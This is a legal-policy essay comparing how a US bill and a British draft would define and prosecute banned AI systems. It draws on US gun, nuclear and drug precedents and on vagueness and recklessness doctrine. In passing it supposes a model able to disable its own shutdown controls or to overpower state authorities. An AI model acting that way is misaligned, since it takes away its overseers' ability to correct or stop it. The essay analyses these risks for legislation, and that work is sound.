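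Both bills use the word "system". The British draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour to inputs "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". A stored file of weights does not respond to inputs until someone runs it, so it may not be an AI system under that definition. Other parts of the draft treat the weights as only one component. Inspectors may demand access to a system's "interfaces, tools and technical functionality". After a conviction, the court must order forfeiture of the relevant weights, training data, software and hardware, including partly trained models and backups. It will normally have them destroyed.

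The distinction matters less for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because the company controls the setup as well as the weights. It matters most when a company publishes the weights and other people write the rest of the system. A prosecutor would then have to show either that the developer helped them build an illegal system or that the weights alone were close enough to an illegal system to count as one. American courts have had to decide a similar question about guns.

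### "Readily converted" and the 21-minute pistol

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires dealers to have a licence, check buyers' backgrounds and mark each firearm with a serial number. It defines a firearm as a weapon that will, "is designed to" or "may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by means of an explosive. Congress combined three of the linking phrases in one sentence, and the Act covers a gun that meets any of them.

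Some companies began selling kits of parts that buyers could make into pistols at home, and argued that a box of parts was not a firearm. Police sent about 1,600 of these untraceable "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The federal firearms agency (ATF) issued a rule in 2022 that applied the act to kits, and manufacturers challenged it.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch's opinion relied on one product, the "Buy Build Shoot" kit. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube. To decide whether that counted as "readily", Gorsuch compared the kit with starter guns, which fire blanks at races and which the act's definition expressly includes. An untrained person can convert a starter gun to fire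 bullets in less than an hour with a drill from a hardware store, and the kit needed no more time, skill or equipment.

The judges did not say how much more work would be too much. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap, and left kits that need more work for later cases. Under ATF's rule, the factors to consider are how long the conversion takes, how easy it is, what expertise and equipment it requires, and whether the other parts are available.

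An AI statute could use most of this list. The mathematics training in *s1* looks as easy as building the pistol if judged by time and equipment, since it took 26 minutes on rented chips. But the researchers first chose their 1,000 problems from about 59,000 and collected worked answers from one of Google's models. If a court counted that preparation, the modification would be fairly hard. Once the researchers had published the problems and answers, anyone could repeat the training cheaply, so the Alibaba model became easier to modify even though the model itself had not changed. The Court did not decide the equivalent question about guns, which was whether ATF could consider templates, tools and instructions sold with an unfinished frame, the part that houses the firing mechanism.

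"Easily" in the American summary would be harder to apply than "readily", because S. 5493 has no example comparable to the starter gun. A drafter could add one by naming a real model and a real modification to it that counts as easy. Courts could then compare other cases with that example, though it would become less useful as methods improved.

Developers can also test a model against this standard before releasing it. In 2025, OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that even this version performed worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold. Such a test gives some evidence that a model is hard to convert, but it cannot rule out that someone will later find a better method.

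The U.S. Supreme Court justices also disagreed about how much warning the gun law gave. Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but thought that honest businesses might have "substantial difficulty" telling which kits were covered. He was reassured that most of the relevant penalties apply only to people who act "willfully", meaning that they know their conduct is illegal. Justice Sotomayor was less worried because a manufacturer can send a product to ATF and ask for a decision. S. 5493 lacks the willfulness safeguard because its criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, as Reason reported. A new regulator could offer decisions like ATF's, but only for a model that somebody has already built.

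Gun owners also objected that if the law treated unfinished parts as the finished product, the government might call the AR-15, a very popular rifle, a machine gun because people can convert it into one. The government said it would not, and the Court noted that a different statute covers machine guns. The objection would apply strongly to AI, because millions of people lawfully use many open models, and a few people could probably train some of those models to do something on a list of banned abilities.

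### "A single function of the trigger"

The machine-gun statute has a much more exact test. Since 1934 it has covered a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". It also covers weapons that can readily be restored to fire that way, and any part designed and intended to convert a weapon into a machine gun.

A bump stock is an attachment that lets a rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's finger, so the recoil from each shot helps fire the next. In her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), Justice Sotomayor listed how fast people can fire rifles with bump stocks.

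| Weapon and shooter | Rounds a minute |
|---|---|
| Semiautomatic AR-15, ordinary person | About 60 |
| Semiautomatic AR-15, professional sport shooter | Up to 180 |
| Semiautomatic rifle with a bump stock | 400 to 800 |
| M16 in automatic mode | 700 to 950 |

The same rifle can fire at very different speeds depending on who uses it and what they attach to it, much as an AI model's score depends on its user and setup. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used bump stocks to kill 58 people within minutes. ATF had decided more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. After the shooting it reversed itself and ordered owners to destroy or surrender their bump stocks.

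The judges held, by six votes to three, that ATF had no power to do this. The trigger of a rifle with a bump stock still resets between shots, so each shot is a separate function of the trigger. They added that the rifle does not fire "automatically", because the shooter has to keep pushing it forward with the other hand. Justice Thomas pointed out that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire but had chosen not to. Justice Alito accepted that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no real difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, but said the remedy was to amend the law.

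A ban on "automated" AI research could fail in the same way. A manager who approves each of an AI system's experiments without reading them contributes very little to the result, as does a shooter who maintains forward pressure. In *Cargill*, the shooter's small contribution was one of the reasons the weapon was legal. A court that took the same approach might decide that research was not automated if a person clicked "approve", unless the statute disregarded perfunctory involvement, as the British draft does for its precursor skills.

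Legislators could follow Thomas's suggestion and ban a result instead of a mechanism. The result could be a rate of fire for guns, and a test score or a measure of damage for AI. But shooters can get a high rate of fire from an ordinary rifle by hooking a finger through a belt loop and pushing the rifle forward. A ban on every weapon that *can* fire 400 rounds a minute might therefore cover most semiautomatic rifles. The trigger test is easy to evade because it doesn't measure speed, but under it the owner of an ordinary rifle can tell that the rifle is legal.

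### "Could lead to"

The broadest phrase in S. 5493, "could lead to", has been in American law before. In 1993 Congress passed the Spratt-Furse amendment, which barred the energy secretary from research and development that "could lead to" the production of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse worried that smaller weapons would be more tempting to use.

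The law was narrower than its main phrase suggests. It carried no prison sentence and applied only to the government department that ran all the relevant laboratories. It expressly allowed work on the safety and reliability of existing weapons, on low-yield test devices, and on preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Officials therefore applied it mainly by deciding which studies to approve and fund.

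Even so, the department came to regard it as a serious obstacle. In 2003 the Bush administration asked Congress to repeal the ban, and Linton Brooks, who ran the department's nuclear weapons agency, argued that it had a chilling effect on research. Scientists cannot know where a new idea will lead, so a cautious one would avoid any work that a lawyer might later connect to a small warhead. The complaint is plausible, but it came from people who wanted to explore such weapons, and it is hard to check because research that nobody started leaves few records. The law was also meant to discourage some of this research.

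The physics of warheads made the phrase especially broad. A modern thermonuclear warhead uses a small fission explosion to set off a much larger one, so almost any work on ordinary warheads could help somebody build a low-yield one. The United States later did roughly that when it modified a submarine warhead from the 1970s to make the far less powerful W76-2, which entered service around the end of 2019.

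When Congress repealed the ban in November 2003, it allowed the department to study small weapons but still required specific authorisation before engineering development could begin. The restriction now depended on what the laboratories were doing rather than where their research might lead, so officials could check compliance against their own project plans.

S. 5493 uses "could lead to" without the features that made the phrase tolerable in the 1993 law. The bill applies to everyone, and violators could go to prison. Safe research is also harder to separate from dangerous research in artificial intelligence than in weapons, since better chips, cleaner data and faster training software might all contribute to superintelligence. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a criminal clause partly because judges had to guess at the risk in an imagined typical case.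 Judges applying "could lead to" would have to make a similar guess.

The British draft uses "could" more carefully. Its reckless offence requires "a substantial risk" that an activity could develop or facilitate superintelligence, and an accelerant must be something people would reasonably expect to make superintelligence "significantly more likely" or more feasible. Both tests depend on probability, though experts would still disagree about the probabilities. Under a literal reading of "could lead to", a one-in-a-million chance would be enough.

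### Why no phrase does both jobs

"Exhibits" is the easiest wording to prove when investigators have the system, because they can show the court what it did. It is also among the easiest to evade, because a company can stop training just short of the banned ability and leave the last 26 minutes to its customers. The sponsors' summary says that the penalties also cover attempts to "circumvent" the ban, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had planned for its customers to finish the training.

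"Could lead to" is the hardest wording to evade, because a developer can't avoid it by leaving out the last step. But almost any AI research might contribute something to superintelligence, and a court couldn't use the phrase to decide which systems are illegal if it covered all of that work. Judges would probably require some minimum likelihood, and the prosecutor would then have to prove a forecast about technology that doesn't exist.

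Making violations easy to prove conflicts with preventing evasion, because people evade a ban by leaving steps undone. A definition that covers only completed steps makes a violation easy to prove but allows this evasion. To prevent it, a statute has to cover steps that nobody has taken, and a court must then decide what would have happened if somebody had taken them. The phrase "designed for" avoids that prediction by basing the test on the developer's purpose, but a company with a broad enough purpose can evade that test too.

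The gun laws partly avoid this problem by combining several phrases. An AI statute could do the same, but specify a fixed budget instead of using the word "easily".

> A system has a listed capability if it passes the test in Schedule 1, or if five engineers could make it pass within 30 days and for no more than $100,000, using tools and data that were publicly available when the developer released the system.

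A prosecutor could prove the second part by hiring five engineers and letting them try, as ATF did when it timed somebody building the pistol. If they succeeded, that would settle the question, provided they used only what was available at the time. If they failed, a better team might still have succeeded, but a jury would have good reason to acquit. A developer can also use the budget to decide how much effort to put into its own tests before release.

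The final words protect a developer whose model becomes dangerous only because somebody else later publishes a better method. For a model on the developer's own servers, a legislature could leave those words out and have the model retested every few months, since the developer can withdraw it. Open weights are more difficult because the developer cannot recall the copies, and a model that five engineers could not convert in March might take one person an afternoon to convert by the following spring.

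## How courts judge whether a prohibition is clear enough

Every criminal law leaves some cases in doubt. American judges can refuse to enforce a law that leaves too many cases in doubt, a defect lawyers call vagueness. They can do this because the Constitution forbids the government to take away anyone's liberty without due process of law. British judges cannot set aside an Act of Parliament, but they can give an uncertain offence a narrower meaning.

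### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

In the 1920s, an Oklahoma law made it a crime for builders on public projects to pay less than "the current rate of per diem wages in the locality". Employers in the same town paid labourers different amounts, so there was no single current rate. If wages ran from $3 to $4 a day, the law might have required $3, $4 or anything between. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck the law down because people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application".

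A vague law also gives too much power to the people who enforce it. A California law required anyone who loitered or wandered the streets to show the police "credible and reliable" identification on request. Officers stopped or arrested one man, Edward Lawson, about 15 times in under two years. The Court struck that law down too, in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), because it let each officer decide what counted as credible. The justices called the need to limit such discretion the more important half of the doctrine.

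Courts still accept a good deal of imprecision. "We can never expect mathematical certainty from our language," Justice Marshall wrote in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on noise near a school that "disturbs or tends to disturb" its classes. The Court read "tends to" as covering only imminent disruption, and thought that people could judge this from what was happening at the school at the time.

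Under *United States v. Williams* (2008), a law is vague if it leaves unclear which fact the prosecutor has to prove, but not just because that fact is hard to prove. Whether a model could break into a particular network within a week is a definite question, even though the answer may be hard to find. A test of whether a model matches "human" performance is indefinite until somebody decides which humans to compare it with.

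### More leeway for business rules, less for prison sentences

Courts accept more vagueness in some kinds of law than in others. The village of Hoffman Estates required shops to get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold pipes and similar goods, challenged the rule before the village had enforced it, and lost in the US Supreme Court in 1982.

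The justices gave several reasons for tolerating more vagueness in some laws than in others. Businesses can read the rules for their trade in advance and ask officials what they mean. Civil penalties do less harm than criminal ones when someone misjudges what the law means. A law that punishes only people who knew what they were doing is less likely to trap the innocent. The justices then interpreted "designed" as referring to features that the manufacturer had given the item, so a shopkeeper did not have to guess what each customer planned to do with a pipe.

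S. 5493 would get some of this leeway because the leading AI companies employ plenty of lawyers and could consult a new department. But the bill also covers a student who keeps a downloaded model, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison. Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Few penalties for a company could be heavier, so a court would probably look closely at the wording even if Congress called the penalty civil.

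### Two clauses that failed

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court considered a law that lengthened sentences for illegally possessing a gun. The sentence was normally at most ten years, but it was at least 15 if the offender had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". That term included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Samuel Johnson got 15 years partly because of an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

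To decide whether an earlier crime fell under that last clause, a judge had to:

1. ignore what the offender had actually done and look only at the legal definition of the crime
2. imagine how people ordinarily commit that crime
3. estimate the risk of injury in the imagined case
4. decide whether the risk was serious enough, using burglary, arson, extortion and explosives as a guide.

The second step had no agreed method. One judge might think of attempted burglary as a fight with the homeowner, and another might picture a burglar who runs away when somebody shouts. Judges could have used crime statistics, a survey or their own instincts, and the law gave them no reason to prefer any of these. The fourth step was almost as uncertain, because the listed crimes are dangerous in different ways and to different degrees. The justices had tried to explain the clause in four earlier cases without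 finding a test that worked. The uncertainties in the two steps together made the clause void.

The government warned that this reasoning would endanger dozens of laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk". Justice Scalia answered that nearly all of them apply to what a defendant did on a particular occasion. If a man fires a gun in a crowded street, jurors may disagree about how much risk is substantial, but they are judging the same event. The Court also rejected the idea that a law is clear enough if some conduct obviously falls within it.

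*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) showed that the main problem was making judges imagine an ordinary case of a crime. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident from the Philippines with two burglary convictions. It relied on a clause covering any felony that "by its nature, involves a substantial risk" of physical force. The clause had no confusing list of crimes, and "substantial risk" was a familiar standard, but the justices struck it down by five votes to four because "by its nature" still required them to imagine an ordinary case. They applied the strict standard for criminal laws, although deportation is civil, because its consequences are so severe. A company facing dissolution could argue for the strict standard on the same grounds.

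### Legal certainty in Britain

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to punish people for something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has taken this to mean that people must be able to foresee what is criminal, if necessary with a lawyer's help. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C without a pharmacist's licence, and French courts disagreed about whether such products were medicines. The European Court still found the law clear enough, partly because it expected a professional trader to take special care in assessing the risks of the trade. It would probably expect at least as much care from an AI company.

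The leading British case is *R v Rimmington* (2005), on the old offence of public nuisance. One defendant had posted 538 racist packages to people around the country. The other had posted some salt to a friend as a joke, soon after the anthrax attacks in America, and postal workers evacuated a sorting office when it leaked. The House of Lords accepted that people must be able to know what the law forbids before they act, and held that public nuisance met this standard if judges kept to its traditional definition, which required harm to the public as a whole. It found neither man guilty of the offence, because separate letters to separate people did not cause that kind of harm and the second man had no reason to expect the salt to leak.

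*R v Misra* (2004) involved a less precise offence. Two hospital doctors failed to notice a patient's serious infection after a knee operation, and he died. A jury convicted them of manslaughter by gross negligence, which requires negligence so bad that it is criminal. The doctors argued that this definition was circular, since the jury had to decide what the crime was as well as whether the doctors had committed it. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the jury's task was to decide whether the negligence was gross, and if it was, the crime followed. The court held that the law has to be certain enough, but not absolutely certain.

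If a British court did find an offence too uncertain, the Human Rights Act 1998 would require it to look first for an interpretation that complied with the Convention. If it found none, it could declare the offence incompatible with the Convention, but the statute would stay in force until Parliament changed it. A British drafter therefore runs the risk that judges will narrow the clause, but not that they will strike it down, as American judges could.

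### "Match or exceed human cognitive performance"

*Connally* is the obvious precedent against this phrase, which comes from the sponsors' summary of S. 5493. Human performance varies, as wages did in Oklahoma, and neither the summary nor Stan's account of the introduced text specifies which level counts. A company would have to guess whether a prosecutor meant an average adult or a Nobel Prize winner. *Kolender*'s objection to arbitrary enforcement also applies, because a prosecutor could use the lower standard against a company they disliked and the higher one for a company they favored.

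The government's best reply is that a jury would be judging a real system. Experts could run the model and compare it with various groups of people, so nobody would have to imagine an ordinary case, as courts did in *Johnson*. A court could also choose the narrowest sensible meaning, as the Supreme Court did in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) when it limited a loosely worded law on "honest services" fraud to bribes and kickbacks. Here, a court could limit "human" to the best individual in each field.

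That reply is only partly convincing. In *Skilling*, decades of earlier cases showed that bribes and kickbacks were the core of the offence. There are no earlier cases on superintelligence, so judges would have to choose both the standard and the number of domains themselves. If the phrase were the only basis for a prison sentence, it would probably be at serious risk of being held too vague. Congress could fix much of this problem by adding one sentence that names the people and the tasks, but it would then have to defend its choice.

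### "Could lead to" superintelligence

This phrase has both faults the justices found in *Johnson*. A judge would have to imagine a future system and how somebody might build it from today's model. The judge would then have to decide, with no guidance from the bill, how likely that outcome must be. *Johnson* at least concerned physical injury, which everybody understands, whereas people disagree about what superintelligence is.

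A defender of the bill could argue that the phrase "could lead to" has very little legal effect. Reason's account suggests that the ban may apply only to the six listed traits, in which case the phrase only explains why Congress chose them. Judges could also follow *Grayned* and read "could" as requiring a close and direct connection. If they still found the general phrase too vague, they could strike it and keep the list, as the Supreme Court did with the four named crimes in *Johnson*.

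The defence works for the list but not for the phrase. If a prosecutor relied on an unlisted trait, such as an unusually good memory, the court would have to judge the phrase on its own, and a conviction would be hard to uphold under *Johnson*. Each listed trait would also need checking. The trait about automating or accelerating AI research has some of the same problem if the court has to imagine a typical laboratory. It would be safer to ask how much the model had accelerated research at the defendant's own company.

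### "Neutralise, displace, circumvent"

ControlAI's draft uses ordinary English verbs for defeating the state's authorities. A judge could read "circumvent" in light of the words around it to mean overcoming the police, not just avoiding them. Sobel's speech to Parliament supports that reading. Pinsent Masons quotes him describing "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize control of critical infrastructure. After *Misra*, a British court is unlikely to reject "serious damage" as too uncertain for a jury, since juries already decide whether a doctor's negligence was gross.

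The best argument that the prohibition is too unclear comes from *Rimmington*, under which people must be able to know what is forbidden before they act. A developer cannot know how well the armed forces and intelligence services would resist its model, because those facts are secret. Legal advice, which helped to save the French law on medicines, would be of little use because the lawyers don't know those facts either.

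Under the American distinction in *Williams*, though, this is mostly a difficulty of proof, because there is a fact about whether a system could defeat the police and seriously damage national security, even if few people can establish it. British judges would probably accept the definition and deal with the unfairness when they considered the defendant's state of mind. The draft's reckless offence helps them do this, because the court must consider how far the risk was foreseeable "given information available to the person". A secret weakness in a police computer would count for much less under that rule. The deployment offence has no such provision. It applies to anyone who "intentionally" deploys or operates a superintelligent system, and it isn't clear whether the person must know that the system is superintelligent. English courts would probably require that knowledge, because they usually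 require knowledge of the central facts for a serious crime unless Parliament has clearly excluded it.

### How a knowledge requirement can save an open-ended ban

Nobody can list every dangerous AI system in advance, and American drug law has dealt with a similar problem for 40 years. Chemists can alter a banned drug slightly and sell the result as a new, unlisted substance, so Congress passed a law on analogues in 1986. It covers a substance intended for human consumption if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a seriously restricted drug and its effects, whether actual or claimed by the seller, are substantially similar or stronger.

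Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", white powders with effects like those of cocaine and amphetamines, to a video shop in Virginia. The packets carried the words "not for human consumption". Prosecutors charged him under the analogue law, and McFadden argued that it was too vague unless they had to prove that he knew what he was selling. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), decided eight days before *Johnson*, the Supreme Court agreed that they had to prove knowledge and described two ways to do it:

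- The seller knew that the substance was illegal under the drug laws, even without knowing which substance it was.
- The seller knew the substance's chemical structure and effects, the features that make it an analogue, even without knowing that it was illegal.

The Court thought this requirement removed any serious worry about vagueness. It protects someone who honestly believes that a packet contains ordinary bath salts, but probably not a seller who hides the packets from the police.

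In an AI law, the first route would cover a company whose messages showed that it knew its model was banned. The second would cover a company that had seen its model break into computers and kept it. A laboratory that downloaded a model without learning that it could hack would not be guilty under either route. *Staples v. United States* (1994) gives gun owners similar protection. Staples owned a rifle that somebody had altered to fire automatically, and he said he did not know it could. The Court held that the prosecutor had to prove he knew this, partly because the crime carried up to ten years in prison.

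But under the second route, the knowledge requirement protects only people who are mistaken about the facts, so a mistake about the law is no defense. Suppose a company knows every test score its model has received and honestly believes that the scores fall short of "human cognitive performance". If the court disagrees, the company knew all the relevant facts and is guilty. The knowledge requirement therefore doesn't make the limit any clearer. In the drug cases, an expert can at least compare two molecules, because the law refers to a published list of drugs. A drafter could copy that by publishing a list of reference models and banning systems substantially similar to them in specified abilities.

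Courts also have to stop prosecutors from turning the knowledge requirement into a formality. In *United States v. Makkar* (2015), two shopkeepers in Oklahoma had sold incense that turned out to contain a drug. They had offered to let the police test it, and to stop selling it until the results came back. The trial judge told the jury it could infer from the men's knowledge of the incense's effects that they also knew about its chemical structure. The appeals court overturned the convictions. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, explained that two drugs can have similar effects but quite different structures, and the law requires similarity in both.

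### Reckless violations under S. 5493

S. 5493 offers less of this protection because its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. American law usually treats people as reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If the bill uses that meaning, a prosecutor would not have to prove that a company knew its model could automate research. It would be enough that the company knew there was a serious chance of this and continued without a good reason.

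Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is less apt for the defendant's mental state. The federal ban on atomic weapons applies to people who "knowingly" take part in making or possessing one. Nobody builds an atomic bomb by accident, but a company trying to make a model better at ordinary programming can accidentally give it a listed trait.

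There is still good reason to include recklessness. The most dangerous decisions in AI may be made by people who hope that nothing will go wrong, and a law that required knowledge would not cover them. If a company estimated a 30% chance that its next model would be able to disable its shutdown controls, and trained the model without extra precautions, most people would want the law to apply.

Recklessness depends on what the company was aware of, which makes it harder to prove against a company that tests its models very little. Such a company may be able to say truthfully that it never thought about the risks, whereas thorough testing would have revealed many of them and produced reports useful to the prosecution. American courts have a partial remedy called wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly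 probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, a standard that a merely careless company would not meet.

A vague definition increases the legal risk for careful companies. Suppose a company's lawyers write that there is a one-in-five chance a court would find its model able to "automate" research. Their memo would be evidence that the company knew of a risk, though the risk concerned the meaning of the law rather than the model. A judge ought to separate the two, but a jury might not. A requirement of wilfulness, like the one behind most of the gun law's penalties, would protect the company. It would also make convictions much rarer, because any company with a favourable legal opinion could produce it in court.

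### What the British draft assumes about the defendant

ControlAI's draft creates an intentional offence and a reckless one, both punishable by up to life in prison. For each, the prosecutor can prove something easier than work on superintelligence itself, and the draft presumes the rest.

| Section | What the prosecutor proves | What then follows | What the defendant can still argue |
|---|---|---|---|
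| 7(2) | The defendant's work was designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill, such as hacking | The work was designed to facilitate superintelligence | The work had a different purpose, or the intended improvement was too small |
| 8(2) | The work resulted in such an improvement, or was materially connected with one | There was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence | The risk was small, if the court allows the argument |
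| 8(3) | The defendant broke a required precaution, and this was materially connected with the risk | The defendant acted with reckless disregard | Any evidence to the contrary |
| 22(1) | An individual took part in activities that contributed to somebody else's offence | The individual committed the offence too | The three-part defence in section 22(2) |

Section 7(2) is a definition, although it works much like a presumption. Once the prosecutor has proved that a company set out to make its model much better at hacking, the company cannot defend itself by showing that the model was nowhere near superintelligence. Nor can it rely on good intentions, compliance with a voluntary safety code, or the fact that the work was a sideline to other research. This is harsh but fairly clear, because a company normally knows what its own project is for. The uncertainty lies in the word "material", which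 requires expert judgement.

Section 8(2) covers improvements that nobody intended. If a company trains a model to write better software and the model's success rate on a hacking test rises from 20% to 60%, the prosecutor can use that result to establish a substantial risk. The prosecutor doesn't have to call a witness to explain how a better hacking model might lead to superintelligence, and the company has to address that question instead.

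The draft does not make clear whether or how the company can rebut the presumption in section 8(2) that the risk was substantial. If the section puts only an evidential burden on the company, the company must produce some evidence that the risk was small, and the prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was not. If the section imposes a legal burden, the company must prove that the risk was probably small. A jury that saw a 40% chance that the risk was small would have to acquit under the first rule, but under the second it would have to accept that the risk was substantial. The section could also mean that the company cannot challenge the presumption at all. Section 8(3) includes the words "in the absence of evidence to the contrary" and section 8(2) does not, which suggests that the drafters wanted section 8(2) to be stricter.

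British judges would probably choose the evidential burden. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught carrying a bag of cocaine said he had not known what was in it, and the Misuse of Drugs Act appeared to make him prove this. Most of the law lords thought they should read the Act as requiring only some evidence, because of the presumption of innocence and the possible life sentence. The same reasoning fits section 8(2) well. An American drafter could not safely copy the section, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume an element of a crime and leave the defendant to disprove it. Congress could get much the same effect with a definition like the one in section 7(2), because legislatures have more freedom to decide the elements of a crime.

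The two presumptions can also together establish recklessness. Under the draft, recklessness requires that there was a substantial risk and that the defendant gave it too little thought or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have. Section 8(2) presumes the first element, and section 8(3) presumes the second. If a company failed to filter its training data as the regulations required, and its model became much better at hacking as a result, the prosecutor would have a complete case without any direct evidence about superintelligence, unless the company produced evidence in reply.

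### Recklessness without awareness

The British draft also treats people as reckless if they never considered the risk. English law once did this more widely. After *R v Caldwell* (1981), a person who damaged property could count as reckless for failing to notice an obvious risk. The House of Lords abandoned this rule in *R v G* (2003), where two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The old rule compared them with a reasonable adult, and the law lords thought it wrong to convict children for failing to see what an adult would have seen.

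ControlAI's version is fairer than *Caldwell* because it compares the defendant with a reasonable person who has "the same knowledge, expertise, and resources". A large AI laboratory therefore faces a higher standard than a student. ControlAI's version also removes the advantage that S. 5493 may give to companies that avoid testing, since failing to consider the risk can itself be reckless. The court must consider any failure to act on warnings or test results, so a company that tests its models and ignores the results could also be found reckless.

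When a court considers what extra precautions a company took, it must ignore those designed to manage the dangers of a superintelligent system rather than prevent its creation, which may discourage useful safety work. Better locks on the server room, for example, might not count if their purpose was to contain the system once it existed. The drafters presumably wanted to stop companies from using such precautions to justify building superintelligence. But the same measure may serve both purposes, and a company that expects no credit for it has less reason to pay for it.

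### Employees, and people who report accidents

Section 22 extends liability to individuals and is the part of the draft that would worry ordinary employees most. Anyone who participates in activities that contribute to another person's offence counts as having committed it. To avoid liability, an employee must show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might amount to an offence, had no reasonable way of knowing that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The prosecutor does not have to prove what the employee knew.

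A technician who replaced faulty chips during an illegal training run would have contributed to it. The technician could probably show the first two things but might struggle with the third, because it is hard to say what steps a technician should take to find out what a company is training. After *Lambert*, a court might again require only some evidence from the technician. A simpler rule would make the prosecutor prove that the employee knew what the project was for. Judges must consider an offender's role and seniority when sentencing, but that helps only after a conviction.

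The draft would require ministers to set up a scheme so that fear of prosecution did not deter people from reporting an accidental result, provided they had taken certain precautions. This would suit a company that found an unexpected ability in a new model. But the offences would take effect three months after royal assent, while ministers would have six months to create the scheme, so for up to three months reporting an accident could mean confessing to a crime.

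The penalty provision also cites the wrong subsection. Section 13(9) makes it an offence to ignore the required precautions, but section 20 sets the fine for breaches of section 13(7), which is about the minister's duty to review an assessment. A court might correct such an obvious mistake, though judges are more cautious when the correction would let them punish somebody.

### Removing the mental state altogether

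Some lawyers would solve these problems by dropping the mental state requirement. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a post written before either bill, argues for strict liability, under which a company is liable for crossing the limit whatever it knew or intended. Health and safety law and export controls already impose liability for risky situations before anybody gets hurt. The post also predicted that a ban would rely on civil fines, as the EU's AI Act does, and that companies could avoid them by complying only with the literal wording of the rules, but both bills instead provide for prison sentences.

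The post also calls for "crisp thresholds", like the concrete precursors that nuclear treaties ban. Strict liability would be hard to defend without such thresholds. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that imposed duties on doctors performing abortions if a fetus "may be viable". Doctors could reasonably disagree about the chance of survival, and the law could punish a doctor who made an honest mistake. AI researchers disagree at least as much about what might lead to superintelligence.

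Strict liability works for speeding because the limit is a number and every car has a speedometer. Congress could also impose fines under strict liability where a company can measure its compliance with an AI law, such as rules on the amount of computation in a training run or deadlines for safety tests. It could reserve prison for people who knew what their system could do, or who knew of a serious risk and took it anyway.

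## Turning a legal definition into a test

Once a court has decided what a prohibition means, someone still has to determine whether a particular system falls under it. A legislature can arrange for this in four ways.

| Method | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed test in the statute | Anyone who runs the test | The US ban on guns that metal detectors miss |
| A test set by a regulator | Officials, who can change the test | The British draft's regulations on precursor skills |
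| A presumption that the developer can rebut | The developer's own measurements, unless it proves an exception | The EU AI Act |
| Expert judgement in each case | Specialists, and then a court | The British draft's rule on "material" improvement |

A developer can run a fixed test in its own laboratory to check whether the statute prohibits its system, but the test goes out of date. An expert can instead consider everything known about the system, though the developer can't be sure in advance what the expert will conclude.

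### A gun and a piece of steel

In the 1980s gun makers began using more plastic, and members of Congress worried that somebody would carry a pistol through airport security unnoticed. The U.S. *Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988* compares each gun with a reference object, the Security Exemplar, instead of listing forbidden materials. The Exemplar is 3.7 ounces (about 105 grams) of a particular stainless steel in the shape of a handgun. An inspector removes the gun's grips, stock and magazine, adjusts a walk-through metal detector until it picks up the Exemplar, and then passes the gun through it. If the gun is less detectable than the Exemplar, nobody may make, sell or possess it. The gun's major parts must also show their true shape on an airport X-ray machine, and a manufacturer may mix barium sulfate into the plastic so that they do.

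Anybody can make a copy of the Exemplar, and the test takes seconds. It also closely matches the situation that worried Congress, which was a person carrying a gun through a detector. An AI exam nearly always has to use a proxy for the situation lawmakers are worried about. Even the Exemplar test cannot guarantee that guards will find the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Undetectable Firearms Act* reports that security operators at the time often failed to recognise all-metal pistols.

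As detectors improved, the act let officials loosen the standard by permitting guns that matched a lighter Exemplar, but it did not let them tighten it. Licensed manufacturers may build a gun to find out whether it passes. The penalty, up to five years in prison, applies only to people who knowingly break the rule. The ban was due to expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. According to The Trace (2024), President Biden signed the latest extension, to 2031, on 9 March 2024, a day after the previous one was due to run out.

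The reference object, the Exemplar, has nevertheless become outdated, because people can now print a plastic gun at home, attach a lump of metal just to set off the detector, and remove it later. In June 2025 Representative Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania proposed dropping the Exemplar. Her *Undetectable Firearms Modernization Act* (2025) would instead have an inspector remove everything except the major components, and would require what remained to contain detectable material.

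### A reference model

The nearest AI equivalent of the Exemplar would be a stored model.

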